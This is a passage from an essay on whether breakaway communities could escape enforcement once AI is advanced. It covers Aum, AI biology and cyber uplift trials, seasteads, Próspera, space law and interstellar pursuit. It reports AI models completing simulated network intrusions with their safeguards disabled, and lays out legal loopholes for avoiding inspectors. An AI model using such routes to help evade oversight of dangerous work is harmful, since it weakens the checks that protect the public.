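Separation is likely to calm people, because someone who can live by their own rules no longer needs to fight over everyone else's. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the past year, and Elizabethtown College lists resolving church or leadership conflicts among their usual reasons for starting them. Such conflicts usually end when one side moves.

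Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues found in 2015 that giving a region self-government lowers the risk of civil war if there has been no fighting there yet. After a war, self-government alone does much less, and seems to need to be combined with a share of power in the national government. Governments choose when to grant self-government, so it is hard to be sure that it caused the difference, but the finding gives partial support to letting dissenters go before a dispute turns violent.

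The opposite worry is that people who leave will group with others like them. Suppose one person in a million would join an attack on everyone else, or 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If everyone lived in random groups of five thousand, only about twenty groups would contain two such people, and almost certainly none would contain five, the size of Bostrom's imagined weapon-building team. If the 8,000 could sort themselves, they would fill one group and part of a second. So even if exit calmed nearly every dissenter, it could still make the world more dangerous by bringing the rest together.

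However, the attackers can also find each other online, and they would be easier to monitor together on an island than in 8,000 separate homes. Their gathering on an island matters most if the island also turns away inspectors.

Studies of radical groups suggest that isolation can change members as well as bring like-minded people together. In *Clandestine Political Violence* (2013), the sociologist Donatella della Porta compared left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious groups that went underground. As members cut their ties, they heard fewer objections, and their ideas grew more closed and further removed from those of their former supporters. Harsh policing often contributed to this. Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, argued in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000) that some religious groups turn violent because outsiders attack them, while others do so because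 they are failing at their own goals and blame enemies for it. She put Aum in the second category. Della Porta chose groups that had already become violent, so her work explains how groups turn violent better than it predicts which ones will. Wessinger also covered confrontations that ended without bloodshed, such as the Montana Freemen's standoff with the FBI in 1996, but a handful of well-known cases isn't enough to estimate how often such groups turn violent.

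Violence over members leaving was a repeated warning sign in Aum's history. In early 1989 Aum killed a member who wanted to leave. Later that year it killed Sakamoto, who was helping parents get their children out. In 1995 it kidnapped a man in Tokyo to find out where his sister, who had run away from the group, was. An authority like Scott Alexander's UniGov, which guarantees that any individual can leave, would have had a reason to visit Aum six years before the subway attack, without having to judge its beliefs or know anything about its laboratory. Enforcing that guarantee would not expose a dangerous group whose members are all content to stay.

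### What AI adds to a small group

Aum had a lot of money, trained scientists, and years to work in private, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. If it lacked the skill, AI might supply that to the next such group, and researchers have begun to measure how much skill it can provide.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the best large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. Experts and skilled forecasters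 had expected 27% and 12%. Both groups said YouTube had been more useful than any single AI model.

So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most tasks before they failed.

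The result was surprising because the models had done so well on written tests. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, recalls that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, though the tasks were ones that people can do at a computer.

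The trial's models are now more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice of a kind that 2026 models no longer give. Participants' poor manual skills were therefore only part of the problem, and a new trial could well find a larger effect, but no results from one have been published yet. The AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with an older one by asking a few novices to write plans, but the result was not statistically significant and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

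AI models have improved much faster at computer attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated company networks, reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 the following month, according to CyberScoop. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, describes tests on a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. Both of those OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even a small commune could afford such an attack, since a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

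The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automated protection but no people defending it, some standard security features were off, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models helping with attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money, better tools or a skilled human partner could improve the results.

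A group that wanted to avoid both safeguards and scrutiny would probably run a model on its own computers. Such models are only slightly behind the best ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, gets as far through the 32-step attack as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. If that gap holds, the islanders could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, before the end of 2027. Defenders would have had the same abilities for longer, but that helps only those who use them to repair their systems.

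Neither line of research measures what the islanders could do. The biology trial tested beginners working alone in a laboratory someone else had equipped, and AISI tested software attacking a simulated company. Better technical help would also be only a partial aid, since it removes just one of the obstacles to an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would associate that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Nobody appears to have published the trial more relevant to a breakaway community, which would give AI to a team of trained biologists working together in a laboratory for months.

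## Seasteads, charter zones and orbital computers: how far they escape the law

The islanders began by buying an island, which under present law would not free them from any government. Hundreds of private islands are for sale, according to The Seasteading Institute's *What is Seasteading?*, but a buyer cannot turn one into a new country because existing governments already claim all the land on Earth. People who want to leave have therefore gone to sea, persuaded a government to lend them land and the right to govern it, or, more recently, looked to space. They hope each route will free them from some rules, but so far nobody seems to have escaped a state that was determined to stop them.

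### Seasteads and the law of the sea

A seastead is a permanent dwelling at sea meant to be politically independent. Patri Friedman, a software engineer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with early support from Peter Thiel. He wanted something like Nozick's framework at sea, where people could tow their homes from one floating community to another. The Institute hopes that thousands of small societies will try different kinds of government, and favours none in particular.

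The main legal obstacle to seasteads is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982). A coastal state has a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles, where its law applies much as it does on land, and an exclusive economic zone extending up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Foreign ships may sail freely through the outer zone, but under Article 60 only the coastal state may build artificial islands there or allow others to. It also has exclusive jurisdiction over those islands, including tax, health, safety and immigration. The Seasteading Institute pictures a seastead 12 miles out, a 20-minute ferry ride from shore. A seastead beyond the reach of Article 60 would be another five hours away on the same ferry.

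The high seas begin beyond the 200 miles, and no state may claim them. Settlers there could register their platform with a country, whose law would then apply on board. If they registered it with no country, any country's warships could board it. McDonough Monroy (2023) argues in *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises* that every state might then be able to enforce its own laws on the platform, though the convention's article on boarding mentions only checking a ship's papers and examining the ship.

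Declaring a new state has not worked either. Sealand, an old military platform in the North Sea, has claimed independence since 1967, but no country has recognised it. Opinio Juris' *Seasteading* (2008) compares such claims to anchoring a dinghy off New Jersey and naming it "Borgentopia". Fateh, in *Is Seasteading the High Seas*, expects the United States to recognise mature seasteads one day, but agrees that recognition depends mostly on politics. American settlers would also have to deal with their own government, and Balloun (2012), in *The True Obstacle to the Autonomy of Seasteads*, stresses how much power the United States claims on the high seas under its criminal law.

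The most promising loophole is a flag from a government that doesn't much care what happens on board. A flag state has to control its ships effectively, but if it doesn't, the only remedy Article 94 offers other countries is to report the facts to it and wait for it to investigate. Article 110 lists the grounds on which a warship may board a foreign ship without any further treaty:

- piracy
- the slave trade
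- unauthorised broadcasting
- having no nationality
- secretly sharing the warship's own nationality

Plague laboratories and unlicensed data centres are not on the list, so an inspector would have less right to board a barge flying a willing country's flag than one flying no flag. The Seasteading Institute is looking for such a flag. It also plans a classification society, which would certify that seasteads are sound, and a partnership with a private flag registry.

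States have closed gaps like this before. Broadcasting is on the list because of pirate radio stations that transmitted from ships off European coasts in the 1960s. In 1965 several European governments, including Britain's, agreed to punish people under their jurisdiction for supplying the ships or buying advertising on them, and Britain put this into law in 1967. Since 2004 the United States has signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other large ship registries to speed up permission to board vessels suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. A treaty on dangerous AI could include similar terms, but they would bind only the countries that signed.

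In October 2023 an organisation called Del Complex announced a fleet of barges full of AI chips, which would operate as sovereign states on the high seas and escape American and European AI rules. Del Complex seems to be an art project, but the legal analysis would be the same for a real company. McDonough Monroy thinks the barges could not become states and that the company might do better to register them with a sympathetic country.

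### The house off Phuket

In early 2019 the company Ocean Builders anchored a small octagonal house off Phuket, Thailand. Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved in. The company planned to build and sell twenty more, according to Simpson's academic account of the project. A Thai admiral said the couple had declared themselves independent of any state's law, according to the Bangkok Post's *Navy begins removal of floating seastead*.

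By the navy's own account, the house was nearly 15 nautical miles from the nearest islands, outside Thailand's territorial sea but inside its economic zone (The Phuket News, *Navy in motion to remove Phuket seastead*, 2019). The navy sent an aircraft to find the house on 12 April and three days later filed a criminal charge of endangering Thailand's sovereignty, which carries a maximum penalty of death. Immigration police cancelled Elwartowski's permission to stay. Officials also found that the boatyard that built the house had no factory licence, and shut it down. The couple had already fled by 22 April, when about 300 naval personnel and three vessels arrived to take the house away (The Maritime Executive, *Thai Navy Tows Away "Seasteading" Platform*, 2019).

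Thailand's legal case was decent but not certain. Article 60 covers every artificial island, but it covers other installations only if they serve an economic purpose or might interfere with the coastal state's rights. A seasteader could argue that one family's floating home does neither, and Thailand could reply that a plan to sell twenty more is an economic purpose. Ocean Builders threatened to sue in an international court, according to The Nation's *Phuket seastead being removed by Navy today* (2019), but no court seems to have ruled. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so the company would have needed a government to take up its complaint, which may be hard to find for people who renounce every government.

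Ocean Builders moved to Panama. In 2020 some of the people behind it bought a retired cruise ship to moor there as a floating community, but they gave up when they couldn't insure it. In *Seasteads on two sides of the world*, the Seasteading Institute described one prototype in Panama and another in the Philippines as of May 2025, and asked the maritime industry to recognise seasteads as legal vessels. The Institute now prefers to start in the protected waters of a host country, where it expects many local laws to apply. An earlier attempt to do this in French Polynesia failed in 2018 after the local government let its preliminary agreement lapse.

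### Próspera

Friedman later turned to land, starting an investment fund in 2019 for charter cities, which are towns built in zones where a state allows separate laws and administration. One of the fund's investments, Próspera on the Honduran island of Roatán, has had far more independence than any seastead.

Próspera's legal basis was shaky from the start. The Honduran Supreme Court struck down the country's first charter-city law in 2012. Congress then dismissed four of the judges and in 2013 authorised a new kind of zone, the ZEDE. According to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), Próspera obtained its own rules, special courts and a separate tax system. Honduran criminal law still applied, and a national committee had to approve the zone's rules. Businesses could choose regulations from various foreign countries, or propose their own and buy insurance against the harm they might do.

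Those rules attracted medical companies. An American start-up called Minicircle ran a small trial there, without approval from American regulators, of a gene therapy that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein involved in muscle growth. Clinics later sold the treatment for about $25,000, and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who is trying to reverse his ageing, flew in to receive it. In early 2024 a two-month gathering called Vitalia brought other people interested in living longer to the zone. None of this put outsiders in danger. But drug approval is one of the ways a government finds out what biologists are doing, so when a zone escapes it, the government knows less about the work done there, even if nobody is hiding it.

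Many Hondurans saw the zones as a surrender of territory. A new government repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022, and in September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional, retroactively to their creation. Próspera is still there, and two years after the ruling, El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras* found that companies in the zones were still operating, but without the legal regime that had attracted them. Próspera's chief executive, Erick Brimen, says it had about 600 registered companies and 3,500 jobs at its peak, and that the repeal kept out another $1 billion in investment.

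Próspera's best defence has been a free trade agreement that lets American investors, such as its parent company, take Honduras to arbitration at the World Bank Group's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). The company argues that the ZEDE law guaranteed a transition of at least ten years, and that the trade agreement, combined with a treaty between Honduras and Kuwait, protects its rights for fifty years. It originally claimed up to $10.775 billion, about two-thirds of the Honduran government's annual budget.

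Honduras argued that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc* reports that the tribunal disagreed, partly because another appeal would have been useless after the Supreme Court had upheld the repeal. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but this did not stop the existing cases.

Both sides have since changed course somewhat. In January 2026 the company cut its claim to about $1.6 billion and said it would prefer "to put aside their differences" (Simson, *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras*, 2026). In March the tribunal refused to hear Honduras's objections to the tribunal's jurisdiction separately because they were too closely tied to the main dispute (Mealey's, *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal*, 2026). A new president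 took Honduras back into ICSID on 16 August, but a senior government lawyer told La Prensa that the state did not intend to settle its arbitration cases for now (*PGR*, 2026). An arbitration expert quoted in El Heraldo expects a decision in 2028 (*Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años*, 2026).

The company may lose. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer, told El Heraldo that the company has grounds to sue but must prove its losses, and that nobody has confiscated any property. If it wins the full amount, Honduras will owe about $150 for each of its roughly 11 million people, but the tribunal probably won't be able to make it restore the zone. So the treaty can make a government pay for ending a zone, but probably can't stop it from doing so. This is useful protection when a government changes its mind for political reasons, but less welcome when it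 needs to close a dangerous laboratory quickly. Investment treaties generally leave governments room to protect public health, but a poor country facing a claim of this size might hesitate.

### Network states and freedom cities

In his 2022 book *The Network State*, the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposes starting a country with an online community, which then buys pieces of land in many countries and finally seeks diplomatic recognition. No existing country appears to have recognised such a community. In 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School in a hotel in Forest City, a development on reclaimed land in Malaysia. Its residents need permission to enter Malaysia and are subject to Malaysian law.

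In 2023 Donald Trump proposed up to ten "freedom cities" on American federal land, and groups linked to Próspera have lobbied for them to have their own regulations. Congress does not seem to have passed a law creating any. The closest existing example is Starbase, Texas, where residents, most of them connected to the rocket company SpaceX, voted 212 to 6 in 2025 to become a city. But Starbase is an ordinary municipality under state law, as Rajneeshpuram was.

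### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to claim territory in space, but it has separate rules for the people and machines sent there, so leaving every country's territory does not necessarily put them beyond the law.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise private missions and makes them responsible for what their companies do in space. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew, wherever they are. A spacecraft is therefore legally a little like a ship, but the country that registers it has more reason than a ship's flag state to care what it does. Other articles and a later convention make a launching state liable for damage its objects cause. If a satellite falls on somebody's house, the state has to pay even if nobody was careless.

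Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty comes closest to an inspection regime. It requires stations, installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to be open to representatives of other member states, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. That notice would give settlers on Mars time to hide violations before a visit. The article doesn't cover satellites in orbit.

Two other gaps would matter more after AGI. First, the treaty's jurisdiction rule applies to objects launched into space, so it is unclear how it would apply to a habitat that robots built from Martian rock. The settlers' home countries would still be responsible for their citizens, but people born on Mars might not have a home country. Second, a member state can withdraw with a year's notice, which is longer than the three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but launching a rocket takes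 much less than a year.

Customers of SpaceX's Starlink internet service agree, under terms of service that readers noticed in 2020, that Mars is a "free planet" and that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". Settlers are to resolve disputes through principles of self-government drawn up when they arrive. No country may claim sovereignty over Mars, so that part of the clause is correct. But lawyers have pointed out that the United States would remain responsible for an American company's activities there, and a contract between a company and its customers can't cancel a treaty between governments. SpaceX also currently needs an American licence to launch anything.

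### Data centres in orbit

Computers are already moving into orbit. In late 2025 Starcloud, a start-up backed by the chip company Nvidia, launched what Foley Hoag's *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026) calls the first satellite data centre. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, for permission to launch up to a million more. Mondaq's *Not Just Science Fiction* counts four such applications under review, the other three for about 51,600, 88,000 and 100,000 satellites. The article also warns that large systems are not imminent. Space has no air to carry heat away, so the computers need big radiators, and replacing a failed server may require a new launch.

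Supporters of orbital data centres mostly want to escape local politics and the electricity grid. CircleID's *Can Orbiting Data Centers Solve Terrestrial Deal Breakers?* describes growing hostility to data centres over noise, water and electricity prices. Eastman (2026), in *Houston, We Have a Zoning Solution*, a post on a partisan American blog, presents SpaceX's plan as an answer to voters restricting data centres on the ground. None of the companies that have applied seems to promote orbit as a refuge from AI regulation. Del Complex did advertise such a refuge at sea, though probably not in earnest.

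Orbital data centres could still weaken AI regulation without anyone intending it. Mondaq's *When Satellites Think For Themselves* argues that AI rules have always relied on knowing where a machine is, and asks how anyone could audit a data centre that nobody can practically visit. That overstates the legal problem, because a registered satellite is under a state's jurisdiction and other countries can track it from the ground. The practical problem remains, because auditors can't get inside an orbital data centre even though it stays under American law. Officials could at least drive to Próspera, which had left much of Honduran law.

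Under an inspection scheme like the one in *AI 2040*, inspectors could partly make up for this by counting the chips before launch and sealing monitoring devices inside each satellite. They could also check every replacement satellite on the ground. If a million satellites lasted five years each, their owner would have to launch about 550 replacements a day.

### What advanced AI could replace

| | Who could stop it | What it needed from outside | Rules it escaped | How the host state responded |
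|---|---|---|---|---|
| House off Phuket | Thai navy | Boatyard, supplies, permission to stay in Thailand | None for long | Towed it away ten days after sending an aircraft to find it |
| Prototypes in Panama and the Philippines | Host governments | Materials, sheltered water, legal status | Few, if any | Let them float |
| Próspera | Honduran Congress and courts | Investors, visitors, a trade treaty | Many taxes and business rules, foreign drug approval | Created the zone, then abolished its legal basis |
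| Orbital data centres | American licensing agencies | Rockets, chips, radio links | Local zoning, limits on water and grid power | Accepted four applications for review |

Ordinary supplies would probably be the easiest to replace. An interviewee told The Independent that settlers on the open ocean would have to import their food, water and energy, but the Seasteading Institute says the house off Phuket made 60 gallons of fresh water a day from a few solar panels. Cheap robots could also handle farming, repairs and much of medicine. Settlers who could build their own platforms and needed few supplies would be less affected by measures like Thailand's closure of the boatyard or Britain's ban on supplying the radio ships. A settlement whose machines made nearly everything could also do without the foreign investors and customers that Próspera needs.

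Chips would be much harder to make, because a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers that five thousand settlers could not reproduce soon, even with very capable AI. Orbital data centres also depend on rockets, which automation might make cheaper long before anyone could build both rockets and chips away from Earth. Until then, whoever controls the chip factories has leverage over settlers that the owners of boatyards and farms no longer have.

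AI could make legal permission cheap to buy, even though it can't create it. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, has an economy of less than $100 million a year. Five thousand rich seasteaders could match that by paying $20,000 each, and in return might get a flag, a seat at treaty negotiations and a government willing to refuse inspectors on their behalf. They would have the protection of a sovereign state, which the couple off Phuket lacked. Larger countries could press Tuvalu to end the deal, but they would have to persuade it to give up half its income.

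Finally, these settlements depend on other people's restraint. Thailand sent 300 personnel to remove an unoccupied seastead. Settlers with automated factories could build enough drones to make a similar operation difficult, though a large power could probably still win. But to people on shore, a settlement that armed itself to keep the navy away would look much like one preparing to attack.

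## Whether distance in space ends enforcement

The Thai navy towed away the house off Phuket ten days after its aircraft found it. If the islanders moved to Mars or to another star, an authority would still have to notice what they were building, decide what to do and send somebody to stop them. Each step takes longer as the distance grows, because no signal can travel faster than light and ships are even slower.

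### Mars and the comets

A radio message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. An inspector there who reported a plague laboratory would wait between 6 and 44 minutes for instructions from Earth, which hardly matters in an inquiry that lasts for weeks. Sending police takes much longer. The trip lasts six to nine months with present rockets, and a good launch opportunity comes only every 26 months, so reinforcements could be almost three years away.

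Governments have coped with such delays before. In January 1808 army officers in Sydney deposed William Bligh, the governor of New South Wales. His replacement arrived from Britain with a regiment nearly two years later. The officers lost power, and a court martial in London later dismissed their leader from the army. Distance alone did not decide such disputes, since Britain had already lost a war against its American colonies, which were much closer.

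A settlement on Mars that still needed chips from Earth would be easier to control than Sydney, because the authority could stop the shipments without sending anybody. Once the settlement could make everything itself, the authority would have to send a force, and the settlers would have months to prepare for it.

Dissenters could also try to hide farther out, among the comets. Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* quotes Robin Hanson, who says that about a hundred billion comets circle the Sun and thinks even that is few enough for hunters to map and track them all. The heat from a large factory on a comet would also show up against cold space. Within the Solar System, then, distance delays enforcement but probably doesn't end it.

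### Around another star

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light-years away. Suppose settlers there begin to build a forbidden weapon. No one on Earth can see this for 4.24 years. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light then needs another 8.48 years, so it arrives 12.7 years after the work began. Even at almost the speed of light, it would arrive about 8.5 years after the work began, so people on Earth can't prevent anything that the settlers can finish sooner than that.

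An authority could still punish the settlers, and the prospect might deter those who expect to be alive when its fleet comes. But some of the people it punished would be children born since the offence. Cutting off supplies would achieve nothing, because a settlement that far away has to make everything itself from the start. To prevent such projects, the authority must therefore have a guard living among the settlers or stop them before they arrive.

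### "Eternity in six hours"

How many people could leave depends on the resources each departure takes. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on the puzzle of why humanity sees no aliens, concludes that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to launch a project to settle every reachable galaxy.

Their plan begins on Mercury, where machines set up a square kilometre of solar panels and start mining. They turn the rock into thin mirrors that orbit the Sun and collect power for more mining. Growth is roughly exponential, so the machines use up the planet in about 31 years. The finished swarm of mirrors powers electromagnetic guns or lasers, which fire probes straight at other galaxies. A probe coasts for most of the journey, then brakes with its own rocket and releases a replicator, a small machine that can build copies of itself. The replicator lands on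 an asteroid, builds factories and eventually a new swarm, and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They argue that this is reasonable because an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into an oak using soil, air and sunlight.

Most of a slower probe's weight is fuel for braking. To stop from a speed *v*, the probe's mass before braking has to exceed its mass afterwards by a factor of

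exp(artanh(*v*/*c*) / *s*)

Here *c* is the speed of light, artanh is a function that grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*, and *s* measures how efficiently the rocket uses propellant. Armstrong and Sandberg put *s* at about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. To stop from half the speed of light, a fission rocket must start with about a million times its final mass, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of roughly 35 tonnes. Stopping from 10% of the speed of light requires only about 12 times the final mass.

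| | Fission rocket | Fusion rocket | Antimatter rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time the swarm needs to power every launch | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |

A group that only wanted to get away would need far less than this, because one successful replicator can build everything else. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts. If half the energy is wasted, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, launching one antimatter probe, including making its fuel, would take as much energy as humanity uses in six days. A fission probe would take about two and a half years' worth. About 70 square kilometres of solar collectors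 at Mercury's distance from the Sun could power one antimatter launch a year. Five thousand settlers with good enough machines could build those collectors, and their descendants or AI systems could eventually occupy far more territory than everyone who stayed behind.

Armstrong and Sandberg expect some groups to want to settle space, including space enthusiasts, certain religious groups, utilitarians who would like to spread value across the universe, and criminals and oppressed people who want to escape. As energy becomes more plentiful, each group gets closer to being able to start on its own.

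### What the plan assumes

The plan assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that they can automate any task a person can do. The second assumption is close to the definition of AGI, once robots are included. The first is more doubtful for a machine that has to work after a billion years in the cold.

Unless replicators can be tiny, small groups will be able to leave only slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as the upper limit for a replicator's mass, from a cautious design published in 1980. With replicators that heavy, the swarm would need between 938 and 11,400 years to power every launch. Sending just one at half the speed of light with a fission rocket would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about 40 million years. At 10% of the speed of light, it would take about 15 years' worth, because the replicator would need much less fuel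 for braking.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe as hard as a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must leave for the most distant galaxies for one to arrive. That number rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many dangerous specks would raise it to about 700 trillion. Dust is also much thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so they suggest launching the long-distance probes from staging points outside the Milky Way.

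The launcher is another difficulty. Even if a probe could withstand a million times Earth's gravity, a gun would need a barrel about 56 million kilometres long, nearly the distance from Mercury to the Sun, to bring it to 99% of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a laser or particle beam would not need a long barrel, but neither would be easy to build in secret.

### Catching a ship that has left

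Suppose a ship leaves Earth at 10% of the speed of light, and a pursuer follows 20 years later at 50%. The ship is then two light-years away. The pursuer gains 0.4 light-years every year, so it overtakes the ship after five years, 2.5 light-years from Earth. In general, if the ship travels at speed *u* and has a head start of *h* years, a pursuer travelling at a higher speed *v* needs *h* × *u*/(*v* − *u*) years to catch up.

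This pursuer could overtake the fugitives but not arrest them, because it would pass them at about 40% of the speed of light, far too fast to board. It could ram them, and each kilogram of the pursuer would hit with the energy of about two megatons of TNT. A reader of Stone's post remarked that starships travelling near the speed of light would be perfect weapons. An authority that wanted the passengers alive would do better to reach their destination first and wait for them.

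If the ship is heading for Proxima Centauri, it will arrive after 42.4 years. The pursuer needs 8.5 years, so it has to leave within about 34 years of the ship's departure to get there by then. The table compares this with faster journeys, measuring all times from Earth.

| Fugitive's speed | Pursuer's speed | Time to close a one-year lead | Latest departure to reach Proxima first |
|---|---|---|---|
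| 10% | 50% | 3 months | 34 years later |
| 50% | 99% | 1 year | 4.2 years later |
| 90% | 99% | 10 years | 5 months later |
| 99% | 99.9% | 110 years | 2 weeks later |

An authority can therefore catch early, slow ships with faster ones invented after they leave. Once fugitives can travel at close to the speed of light, pursuers can't be much faster, so even a short lead is enough to reach a nearby star before being caught. Catching them is harder still if they set out from a settlement at another star, because years may pass before Earth learns that they have gone.

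A pursuer that arrived after the settlers might still be able to stop them, since a new settlement would have little industry. But on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a settlement that began with one square kilometre of panels, in sunlight as strong as Mercury's, could collect enough energy for its own probe within six or seven years. After that, stopping the first settlement would no longer stop the expansion. The settlers might also defend themselves. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone suggests that massive fields of debris around a star could destroy anything arriving at near light speed. Settlers could use such fields against police as well as invaders.

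On very long journeys, a slightly faster pursuer can overtake fugitives who left much earlier. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave 250,000 years after one travelling at 90% and still reach the Andromeda galaxy first. But the pursuers would have to know that the fugitives were going to Andromeda, and the fugitives could send probes in many directions. If they launched a thousand and the authority had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

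For this reason, Armstrong and Sandberg think the best way to prevent escapes is to get everywhere first. A dominant group could fill most of the reachable universe with "police probes", which might do nothing except stop unauthorised settlers. By their estimates, this would take few resources, and even the farthest probes would be only a few generations removed from the first ones, so their instructions would have little chance to change. But a government would have to occupy billions of galaxies to be sure of stopping even a few dissidents from leaving.

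### Whether a superintelligence would come first

A reader told Stone that a superintelligence would be in charge before anyone settled the stars. The reader also expects it to have developed every technology that physics permits. In this reader's view, it would control matter wherever people settled, so nobody living there could start a catastrophe. Outsiders would pose little threat because every mature civilisation would have much the same technology.

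Stone replied that the moment that matters is when expansion becomes inevitable, not when it is complete. That could happen with the first mission, if the settlers or their machines found more settlements without a government that travels with them. That mission might leave before anyone has built a superintelligence.

The pursuit calculation makes such an early departure less alarming. Stone also thinks the first settlers would probably not hurry on to the next star, which would give pursuers more time. Stone prefers preventing launches altogether, but calls this "more of a personal preference than a strong opinion".

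The reader is probably right about ships with people aboard. In the Metaculus forecasts that Stone cites, the median date for the first such mission is 2248, with a 25% chance that it leaves by 2116. Machines could go much sooner. Delaying superintelligence, as *AI 2040* recommends, would also lengthen the period that worries Stone if other AI kept improving rockets and factories in the meantime. A superintelligence can stop a launch only if it is in charge. If rival powers each had a superintelligence, one of those powers might sponsor a group that wanted to leave.

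### Galaxies that drift out of reach

At very great distances, enforcement eventually becomes permanently impossible. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. About three of them become unreachable every year.

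An authority on Earth could control even less. If it sends a ship more than about 8.2 billion light-years away, measured by today's distances, neither the ship nor any message from it can return. Only about 2 billion galaxies lie within that limit. In the other nine-tenths of the affectable universe, a police probe could act on the instructions it left with, but nobody on Earth would ever learn what it did.

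Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that fugitives could use the expansion of the universe to escape, by heading for the edge so fast that by the time anybody notices, it is too late to catch them. This would be hard, because a pursuer that leaves a year later loses only about one light-year of its maximum range of 16.5 billion light-years. If both ships keep a constant speed, a one-year lead lasts forever only if the fugitive's speed is within about 6 parts in 100 billion of the pursuer's. For any escape in the next few million years, an unknown destination or an equal top speed would protect fugitives much better than the expansion would.

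Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies, including the Milky Way, that gravity holds together. Other groups will be isolated from each other at about the same time. Because disasters could then no longer spread between groups, Ord suggests that each outpost might have much more liberty in how it is run. Claim 2, that a small community could do catastrophic harm to everyone, would be false. But nobody could rescue the victims of a cruel settlement in another group.

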